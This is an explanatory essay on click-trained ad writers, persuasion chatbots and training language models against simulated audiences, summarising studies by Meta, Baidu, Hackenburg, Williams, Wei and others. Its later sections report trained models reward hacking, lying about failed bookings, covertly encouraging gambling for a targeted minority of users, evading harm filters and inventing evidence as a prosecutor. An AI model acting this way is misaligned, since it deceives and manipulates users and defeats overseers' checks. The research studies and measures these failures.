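An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds measures little more than the direct effect on those users. Changing everyone's feed would also affect people indirectly, through what others see. Suppose angry posts in one district raise each reader's hostility by 0.02 standard deviations directly, and everyone's by another 0.10 through arguments with friends, local news coverage and the way candidates talk. The experiment would measure 0.02, although removing the posts from every feed would reduce readers' hostility by 0.12. The indirect effect can also work in the opposite direction. If a ban on Facebook ads led campaigns to buy more television time, voters might hear just as many attacks as before.

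Short experiments have a similar limitation. Six weeks without Facebook can't undo ten years of friendships, habits and followed accounts, as the results from X suggest. Cunningham roughly adjusted for such differences between the 2020 feed experiments and the full history of social media, and estimated that the total effect on polarization might be 10 or 20 times what the experiments would measure. The experiments had ruled out effects above roughly 0.03 standard deviations, so the total could be as high as 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. For comparison, affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years.

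Cunningham doesn't think social media caused most of this growth. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the increase since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan anger. He also argues that other countries haven't seen a similar rise, but this is harder to assess because Stray and colleagues cite research showing long-term increases elsewhere. His multiplier is guesswork, as he more or less admits, but assuming that the total effect equals the experimental one would probably be a worse guess.

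Researchers could capture more of the missing effect by changing everyone's feed in some towns and comparing those towns with others, because people would then talk to neighbors whose feeds had changed in the same way. This would still miss any change in what national politicians say, since they speak to all the towns at once.

That gap matters for message testing because testing first affects the people who write messages. If European parties did become more negative to suit Facebook's 2018 metric, as some of them told the company, users with ranked feeds, users with chronological feeds and people who had left Facebook could all hear the harsher language, online or on the news. Measuring this effect would require comparing what politicians said before and after a platform changed its metric, ideally in places where the change came at different times. Stray and colleagues expect that their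 alternative feeds would reduce polarization further if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because people would then have a reason to write different posts.

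## How test results become training data for language models

Party staff who notice which posts do well learn from a few hundred results at most. A company that stores the results of millions of message tests can train a language model on all of them. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with AdLlama, a model that writes ad text for Facebook.

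AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a feature of Meta's software for setting up ads. An advertiser types an ad, the model suggests other wordings, and the advertiser can run up to five versions. When Meta launched the feature in November 2023, the model had been trained to imitate ads rewritten by a larger language model. A later version also imitated examples written by contractors, but neither version was trained on data about which ads people clicked.

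### From old ads to a reward model

Before Text Generation existed, advertisers could submit several texts of their own for one ad and let Facebook find out which got the best response. This left Meta with records of ads that had the same image, title and targeting but different text. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, then paired texts from the same ad, which gave them about 7 million pairs. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click rate as preferred.

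Suppose Dana Reyes's campaign ran two texts under the same photo of a hospital, and 3.4% of viewers clicked on the first and 2.9% on the second. That result becomes one training example, in which the first text is preferred to the second. The reward model learns from such examples using the same formula that chatbot developers use to learn from raters' choices, except that click rates, rather than raters, determine which text is preferred. The team also tried training a model to predict each text's click rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

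The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, where a coin toss would get 50%. Some of the errors are due to chance. A text with 2,000 views and a 3% click rate gets about 60 clicks, and at that rate two equally good texts would differ by ten or more clicks over a third of the time. Facebook's delivery software may also have shown the two texts to different kinds of people, even if their targeting was identical, as Braun and Schwartz found in platforms' A/B tests.

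Even a weak judge is useful if it can score many drafts for free before any user sees them. If scores and click rates both follow a bell curve, 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Picking the highest-scoring of ten drafts would then raise the click rate by 1.54 × 0.22, or about 0.34 standard deviations, according to the formula for choosing headlines.

### Reward minus two penalties

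In the last stage, the language model goes through reinforcement learning, the same loop of scoring and adjustment that developers use for chatbots, with the reward model scoring its new versions of existing ads. Training searches for the model π that gets the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − α × length(y).

Here *x* is the advertiser's original text, *y* is the model's new version, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that version.

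The second term is a penalty for drifting away from π_ref, the model that training started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. Here it is the average, over texts the new model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each text has become. If the original model would have written a text once in 1,000 attempts and the new one writes it once in 50, that text contributes log 20, or about 3. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on ads that people ran, so its scores are less reliable for text that looks nothing like them.

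The third term penalizes length, measured in tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The team added it because the model tended to write ads that were too long. The weights β and α set how much each penalty counts.

Suppose β is 0.1 and α is 0.01. One draft scores 2.0, has 40 tokens and is as likely as it was before training, so its total is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. Another scores 2.5, but it has 70 tokens and has become 20 times as likely, so its total is 2.5 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 1.5. Training will favor the first draft, although the reward model scores the second higher.

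The penalties were not enough on their own. After a certain point in training, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant even as the reward model's scores kept rising. This is known as reward hacking, in which the language model learns to write text that the reward model overrates. Jiang and colleagues dealt with it by using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments to choose which version of the language model to keep from training.

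### What the Facebook test measured

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the improved imitation model. Click rates were 6.7% higher for advertisers who had AdLlama (p = 0.03), or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the improvement is probably real but may be much smaller or larger than 6.7%.

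Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, but not more ads. The team takes this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But it makes the main result harder to interpret, because Facebook's software favors the variations that perform best. An advertiser with more variations could get more clicks even if the average text were no better. The 6.7% is the effect of giving advertisers the tool, and better wording may account for only part of it. Since both groups had a language model, the test can't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

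The paper calls clicks a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to provide a reliable training signal. It doesn't report whether the ads were accurate, whether users bought anything, or how the ads affected them. As one safeguard, the advertiser has to approve every text and can edit it first. A shop owner knows whether an advertised sale is real, but profits from the extra clicks even when it isn't.

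### Click-trained text at other companies

Several Chinese platforms have built similar systems, and their published results use different baselines:

| Company | Text | Result in live use | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Facebook ads | Click rate up 6.7% | A model that imitated curated ads |
| Alibaba | Product titles | Click rate up 1.11% | Titles written by people |
| Kuaishou | Notifications about videos | Click rate up 14.08% where the new text replaced the old | The company's earlier language model |
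| Baidu | Search ads | Rate of clicks that led to a sale or other goal up 9.19% | The company's earlier system |

Only Alibaba compared its model with human writers. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) first asked a language model that had not been trained on clicks to write product titles. Shoppers clicked on these 9.83% less often than on the existing human titles. The team then tested a million machine-written titles on real shoppers and trained the model on those that got more clicks than the human titles they were tested against. In a new two-week test, the trained model's titles got 4.76% more clicks than the human ones. To reduce the influence of luck, the researchers ran two identical tests in parallel and halved the weight of a result if the two disagreed. The model could already write fluent titles but had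 lacked information about what shoppers click on.

Kuaishou, a video platform, trained a model to write notifications by imitating past ones, giving more weight to those with high click rates. It decided against using reinforcement learning to raise clicks further. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *PushGen* that people are much more likely to click on a notification that mentions a celebrity or a specific number. They tried reinforcement learning and related methods, and warn that a model trained this way can learn to add such details even when they aren't in the video. They therefore use their reward model only to choose among finished drafts. It may still choose a false draft, but that doesn't teach the writing model to produce more false ones.

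The search company Baidu has tried to include accuracy in the reward. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on predicted sales and similar outcomes instead of clicks alone. They also rewarded correctness and penalized exaggerated claims. In *INTERACTOR*, another Baidu team, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), measured whether the advertiser's web page supported what the ad said. On a scale from 0 to 1, Alibaba's method scored 0.634 and Baidu's previous best system, which already had a reward for faithfulness, scored 0.726. The team's new system scored 0.872 with no loss in predicted clicks. It has served more than 140,000 advertisers since late May 2026.

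The new system did better because a second language model writes comments on which phrases the web page doesn't support, and the first model rewrites them. When Wei and colleagues removed the comments and kept only a pass or fail grade, faithfulness fell to 0.706. Alibaba's method was designed for short titles, so it was at a disadvantage in writing longer descriptions. An ad that is faithful to the advertiser's page can also be false if the page is false. But the results suggest that an ad writer trained on clicks needn't become less accurate, provided that somebody measures accuracy and pays for a system that corrects mistakes.

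### Training a chatbot to change minds

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on changes in opinion instead of clicks. In their three British experiments, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, while a later version of the article reports 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. The later count is more likely to be right, because participants could have more than one conversation, according to the preprint's methods section.

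The team trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 of these conversations. At each turn, it chose the chatbot's reply from 12 candidates in one experiment and from 20 in another. The scores were used only to select replies and not to train the chatbot, whereas AdLlama did learn from its scores.

The openly available models gained 2.3 points on average. A small one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) went from an effect of about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that groups with little computing power could therefore build very persuasive chatbots. But these groups would also need the reward model, which the team built from a much larger model and tens of thousands of paid conversations. The conversations alone would cost about $140,000 at $2.50 each, the price Hewitt and colleagues assumed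 for a survey response.

The reward model added only 0.6 points on average with models that companies such as OpenAI had already post-trained. The researchers suggest these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

Other ways of making the chatbot more persuasive had mixed results. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect. Models initially trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive. Personalization added 0.43 points, and no version added more than one point, even when the model knew the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine other facts about them. The largest difference was between two versions of GPT-4o that the team believes are the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version,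 apparently because OpenAI had changed the model's post-training.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change in their views. The combinations of model, instructions and training that the researchers predicted would work best had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

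These figures come from paid participants, and few voters would choose to debate housing policy with a chatbot for nine minutes. The models are also old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tests seven newer models, notes that earlier studies stopped at GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta.

### Why persuasive chatbots made more false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values and starting by drawing out the person's own views both did worse than the simple instruction.

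Chatbots tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims, with each extra claim associated on average with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the density of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across the experiments, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained. These are correlations, because the researchers randomized the instructions and not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a chatbot sound more serious or better informed.

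To check the claims, the team had GPT-4o extract 466,769 of them from the conversations and a version with web search rate each one. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but changes that made a chatbot more persuasive usually made it less accurate as well:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
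|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for GPT-4o from March 2025 |

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims are more persuasive than true ones, since a chatbot can always invent convincing evidence, or are a by-product of making more claims with less care. When they told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it did not become more persuasive (the estimate was 0.7 points lower, within the range of chance). Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims also had no positive link with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

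The evidence therefore favors the by-product explanation, though the test with invented facts was weak. An increase of 2.5 points means one more false claim in every 40, too few to change anyone's opinion much. Imitation training also improved accuracy without making the models less persuasive, which suggests that persuasion doesn't depend on falsehood.

If so, a developer could penalize false claims and lose little persuasive power, much as Baidu improved faithfulness without losing predicted clicks. Without such a penalty, people hear a lot of false information either way. In the most persuasive combinations, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

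### Simulated audiences as a first screen

A reward model needs thousands of past results to learn from, which most campaigns don't have. A cheaper option is a simulated audience, a general-purpose language model that plays voters or customers and reacts to drafts. Akashic's *Resonance* already sells campaigns message tests on "virtual voter panels" and presents them as an alternative to focus groups that cost $5,000 to $15,000 a session. According to EMARKETER's *For marketers, synthetic audiences are the new focus groups*, marketers use simulated groups to speed up creative work, and a television advertising agency has launched its own tool for testing ads in advance.

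*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo et al., 2026) offers political parties guidelines on when to use simulated focus groups. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Here come the synthetic voters*, Novelli advises against using them to find out how people make sense of politics, because they miss the silences and embarrassment of a real group. The guidelines treat message testing as a separate use. Simulated message tests are also easier to check, because researchers can compare the results with a real experiment.

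The largest such comparison is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), a study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. The researchers collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the 469 real ones. The correlation remained high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering results. An earlier working paper on the project, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. But the simulations consistently overestimated the size of the effects, so a campaign could use them to rank messages but not to decide how much to spend on the winner.

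A campaign's task is also harder than the one that produced the 0.85 correlation, because a campaign has to rank similar messages with the same goal. The 0.85 covers effects from 70 different experiments, some of which tested much stronger treatments than others. The *Nature* study also examined 15 "megastudies", large experiments that compare many ways of achieving one outcome. The correlations there were lower, about the same as those for the pooled forecasts of experts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 field experiments, with worse performance on complex social issues.

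*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* is more cautious, concluding that simulated participants sometimes resemble real ones but are unreliable. It recommends combining model predictions with human data. The polling company Gallup is comparing simulated answers with those of its own survey panel, and has found them close enough to continue. Its early results cover what the public thinks, not how a message would change those opinions.

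Even a mediocre simulation could help a campaign that can't afford large surveys. Swayable's 2020 downballot tests averaged 348 respondents per ad. If the ads' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, results from samples of that size correlate with the true effects at only about 0.35. A simulated audience whose predictions had the same correlation would be just as useful for picking the best ad and would cost almost nothing.

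Combining the two would work better still. With 25,000 respondents, Reyes could test ten ads and expect to gain 0.54 points over the average ad. Suppose she instead has software write a hundred drafts, uses a simulated audience with a correlation of 0.35 to choose the best ten, and tests those on the same number of people. The ten finalists would be about 0.3 points better than the average draft, and the survey would add another 0.5, for a total of about 0.8, so the screening makes the extra drafts worth producing.

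The calculation depends on that 0.35, which may be too optimistic for an untrained simulation. Jung and An asked a small model to choose between headlines, and it did little better than chance until they trained it on past headline tests. A firm with a large archive of real tests could therefore screen messages much better than a campaign that only asks a chatbot to imagine an undecided voter.

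## What experiments with simulated audiences show about training for approval

A developer can also use a simulated audience's reactions to train a language model. Three research teams have done this to study how models behave when trained to win approval, votes or belief. Simulation let them run thousands of conversations that would have been expensive with paid participants and, in the case of a chatbot advising people with addictions, unethical. But every result depends on how the simulated people behave.

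### Simulated shoppers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They were always instructed to stay faithful to the source.

The model wrote two versions of each message. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and each chose one. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the version most of them chose. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict their comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with the untrained model on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles.

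Their abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. Neither pair describes a single model. Llama gained 6.3 points in sales by imitation, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from Llama with text feedback. The gain in votes is Llama's, and the 22.3% is Qwen's. The increases in harm are also relative to low starting rates, as the results for text feedback alone show:

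| Task | Model | Gain over the untrained model (points) | Type of harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
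| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

A gain of 5.9 points means simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 55.9% of the time. "Disinformation" here means any figure that isn't in the source, as when a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. GPT-4o did the checking, and it would have passed a false claim that contained no number. El and Zou also counted populist phrases such as "take back". The share of campaign statements containing them rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. A candidate can use such phrases honestly, so this increase is a weaker sign of harm than an increase in invented figures.

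Some of the changes are too small to interpret. When Qwen learned sales by imitation, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, about five more pitches in 1,024, and sales rose by only 0.08 points. Chance could easily produce that difference in misrepresentation, since GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times and got rates from 0.7% to about 1.1%. The social media results are clearer. Under the same kind of reward, the number of Qwen's posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49, which chance can't explain, while the number for Llama, a similar model, fell from about 80 to 57.

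The results also depended on the audience. The main audience consisted largely of fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist phrases again increased on average, but invented numbers in campaign statements did not, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. With this audience and text feedback, Qwen gained 7.8 points in sales while its misrepresentation rate barely changed, so a larger gain did not always come with more harm.

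El and Zou checked only one result on real people, the one for sales pitches that Llama wrote after training with text feedback. Thirty-eight participants compared trained and untrained pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. The reported significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, even though each person made about two dozen. The result suggests that sales gains can carry over from simulated shoppers to real ones. It doesn't suggest that people rewarded deception, because only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have misrepresented its product at the measured rate of 2.6%.

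### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Companies train chatbots on users' ratings, as OpenAI did for a 2025 update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied the practice in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to reply more as it had in the first group and less as it had in the second, then started another round with the new version.

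They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a wish to gamble, steal, use drugs or the like | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip or event | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | The good mood of users who went ahead | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
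| Political questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers had built these incentives into the simulation. In the therapy conversations about overspending, for example, they told the rating model that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision. They also told the booking chatbot, in its instructions, that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. The experiment therefore can't show how often real users reward bad advice, but it does show that the model's earlier safety training quickly failed once bad advice earned better ratings.

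Most people who ask for help with gambling presumably don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users rewarding harmful answers. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognize these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A small calculation shows why this pays. Suppose users rate two possible replies as follows:

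| Reply | Users who want encouragement | All other users |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages gambling | 9 | 2 |
| Advises against it | 4 | 8 |

If the chatbot can't tell users apart, encouraging them all earns a higher average rating only when more than about 55% of them want encouragement. If it can, encouraging even one user who wants it raises the average. When two users in a hundred want encouragement, encouraging only those two raises the average rating from 7.92 to 8.02, which a company tracking the average would see as a slight improvement.

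At first, the chatbot had notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on its advice, but it didn't need those descriptions. In a follow-up experiment, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, and the chatbot learned to encourage people who liked red. In another, all users opened the conversation the same way, so the chatbot had to work out what they wanted as they talked. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded them and in 20% of conversations with the others.

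Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Personal profiles added little to persuasion in the microtargeting experiments, but in this training loop they helped the chatbot identify the people who would reward harmful behavior.

### Why filters and safety data only partly helped

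Mixing examples of safe behavior into the training data did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues took the examples from two public collections of human judgments about harmful and harmless replies. This was true even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

It did make the chatbot look better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. But those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Training on users' ratings often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the scores were the same as the original model's. A chatbot that misbehaves only with a certain kind of user will pass any test that doesn't include that kind of user.

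The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations with harmful replies before the chatbot could learn from them. This worked better, but none of the four versions they tried was reliable in every setting. In therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the borderline ones that passed were enough to teach the chatbot harmful behavior.

In the booking setting, the filter missed subtler tactics, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see errors and that hiding one counted as deception. Once the filter made lying useless, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and instead discouraged people from booking, for instance by suggesting other dates or destinations. It still avoided mentioning failures because users gave better ratings when they didn't hear about them.

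Reading the model's written reasoning didn't help much either. When the researchers asked the therapy chatbot to explain its goals before answering, its explanations almost always described harmful advice as good for the user.

### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a juror's mind

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded change of belief instead of approval. This team, from Microsoft Research and Princeton University, is unrelated to the Baidu team that worked on faithful advertisements. It used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, with 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing. A language model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. It sent three messages to a simulated juror, a larger model that reported the probability of guilt after each one. Apart from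 a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

the juror's final belief in guilt − the juror's initial belief.

The evidence list was fixed, so a checker could tell whether the prosecutor had invented something, which is much harder in an open political debate. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The two prosecutors, Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had instructions to be honest about what they presented.

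After 100 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter model raised the stubborn juror's belief by 86 points, up from 49 before training. It also invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. Nearly all trials with a stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral juror. In one case, the prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house, although the case archive ends in 1913. The trained prosecutors also made more false claims than before on tasks outside the training, such as selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

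After adjusting for the strength of each case, Wei and colleagues found that misrepresenting evidence, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics associated with the largest changes in belief. Logical argument also worked. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could favor whichever ones the model found first.

### Penalties, demonstrations and fabrication detection

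Wei and colleagues tested several ways to keep the prosecutor honest. They gave it definitions of 31 permitted and 11 forbidden tactics, and also trained some versions on trials in which no forbidden tactic appeared. These steps initially reduced misconduct by up to 45%, but the effect faded once the model was again rewarded only for belief. The model sometimes listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning just before using them.

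Changing the reward worked better. The team subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden tactic that a checking model found in a trial:

reward = change in belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used.

Suppose an honest case raises the juror's belief by 0.60, and a dishonest one, with invented evidence and an instruction to reach a particular verdict, raises it by 0.86. The honest case earns 0.60, while the dishonest one earns only 0.86 − 0.60 = 0.26.

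The best trade-off between honesty and persuasiveness came from combining the list of rules, clean demonstrations written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and the penalty. This reduced the average number of forbidden tactics by 72% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one. Both models still became more persuasive, by 31% and 48%, though these gains were well below the roughly 75% and 130% seen when belief was the only reward. The balance was about as good as that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger models.

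The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts. One possible reason is that it counted types of misconduct rather than instances. A prosecutor that had already invented a witness received no further penalty for inventing a document. A penalty for each false claim might work better, but the team did not try one.

Training the prosecutor to be believed had made it worse at spotting its own false claims, especially mid-trial, so some of its fabrications may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies. The researchers also trained it to recognize fabrications, and it learned to identify false claims almost perfectly. Yet it used forbidden tactics about as often as before. The reward still favored invented evidence, even when the prosecutor could recognize it as false.

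The same model served as the juror, the checker that imposed penalties and the judge of the final results, so a prosecutor could have learned to hide misconduct from that particular model. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 trials, including some from prosecutors trained with the penalty. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. The largest prosecutor had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the models companies sell today.

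### What a simulated listener misses

Wei's simulated jurors were very easy to persuade. The prosecutor moved a "stubborn" juror from 10% to 96% in three messages, which has no parallel in the experiments with people. The most persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved real participants by 15.9 points. The difference is very large, even though people hold political views more firmly than views about an unfamiliar trial. The jurors' instructions also said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true", so they had no reason to doubt the surveillance video, but a real juror would not have believed it.

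*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated readers with real ones. The researchers asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read Reddit comments. Six language models then each simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality traits and initial opinion. Five of the six got the average final opinion about right. But the simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, and by less each time. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing.

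That last failure matters most for training, because training depends on ranking one message above another. A simulated audience can get the average right and still teach a model to write the wrong things. Pohl and colleagues also found that simulated readers agreed with each other about the best comments far more than real readers did. A model trained on such an audience can win over almost all of it by learning to appeal to a single shared taste.

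Differences in taste between simulated and real audiences may also make fabrication look more effective than it is. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used an online forum where people state whether a reply changed their view. Language models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals. If simulated jurors are too easily impressed by documents and witnesses, a prosecutor will learn to invent such evidence. In the British experiments, false claims had no such advantage with real people.

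Simulated audiences can be improved by having them track their beliefs or by using a stronger model. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), ordinary simulated listeners scored 64 for human likeness, those that kept an explicit record of their beliefs and updated it after each message scored 81, and a human reference scored 80. In Jung and An's headline tests, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the winner 72.1% of the time without any training on clicks, between the small model's results before and after such training.

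Experiments with people give mixed evidence on whether more training makes a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing (0.03). Texts from GPT-4 were no more persuasive than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the results of larger experiments. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that gains with simulated listeners will appear in full with real ones.

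### When a false claim earns a good rating

These weaknesses cast doubt on the sizes of the effects, but not on the incentive the three experiments share. In each, the audience gave its verdict before it could find out whether a claim was true. El and Zou's shoppers never received the product, the travelers never arrived at the airport, and the jurors trusted the evidence. The reward did not measure accuracy unless the researchers added a measure of it.

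How far this applies to real users depends on how often they discover a false claim before they rate it. Call that probability *q*. Suppose a traveler gives a 9 to a chatbot that convincingly claims to have booked a flight, a 4 to one that admits the booking failed, and a 1 to one caught lying. Lying then earns more on average when

9 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* > 4,

that is, when *q* is below 62.5%. In the simulations, *q* was close to zero. A real traveler would probably ask for a confirmation number, but perhaps not before tapping the thumbs-up button.

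Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found evidence of this problem with real people. They trained models on human preferences in the usual way, without asking them to mislead anyone. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether the answers were correct, which was too little time to check them. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people approved wrong answers more often, by 24.1% for questions about a long text and by 18.3% for programming problems.

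The chance of discovery also varies between uses. A shopper learns what a watch case is made of when the package arrives and can return it, but a voter who reads a false figure in a campaign statement may never find out. Developers could raise *q* by asking for ratings later, after the traveler has tried to board, or by paying someone to check a sample of answers before those answers count toward the reward. Neither would help much with the gambler who wanted encouragement, because he may know the advice is bad and still give it a thumbs up.

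## What happened when deployed chatbots were tuned on users' reactions

The simulated users in those experiments rewarded whatever the researchers had told them to reward. Companies have also tuned chatbots on the reactions of real people, and a few have published the results.

### Longer chats and returning users on Chai

Chai is an app where people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described how they used the behavior of Chai's users to make the characters more engaging. The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion parameters. The team had trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland.

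The team trained a reward model on what users did after each reply. Some kept chatting, some left, and some pressed a button to get a different reply. The live app used the reward model to choose among four drafts at each turn, as in the British persuasion experiments.

The researchers then randomly assigned new users, at least 10,000 per group, to different versions and followed them for 30 days. The changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model:

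| What the reward model predicted | Messages per chat | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 of every 100 new users were active on day 30 with the original chatbot, about 13 would be active with the best version.

The version that lengthened chats the most did the least to bring people back. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. One possible reason is that people will answer a question or a cliffhanger even if they are losing interest, whereas they ask for a different reply when they are unhappy with the one they got. In the 30-day test, the version with the 30% gain in retention had chats only 17% longer, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that chats up to 70% longer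 produced that gain.

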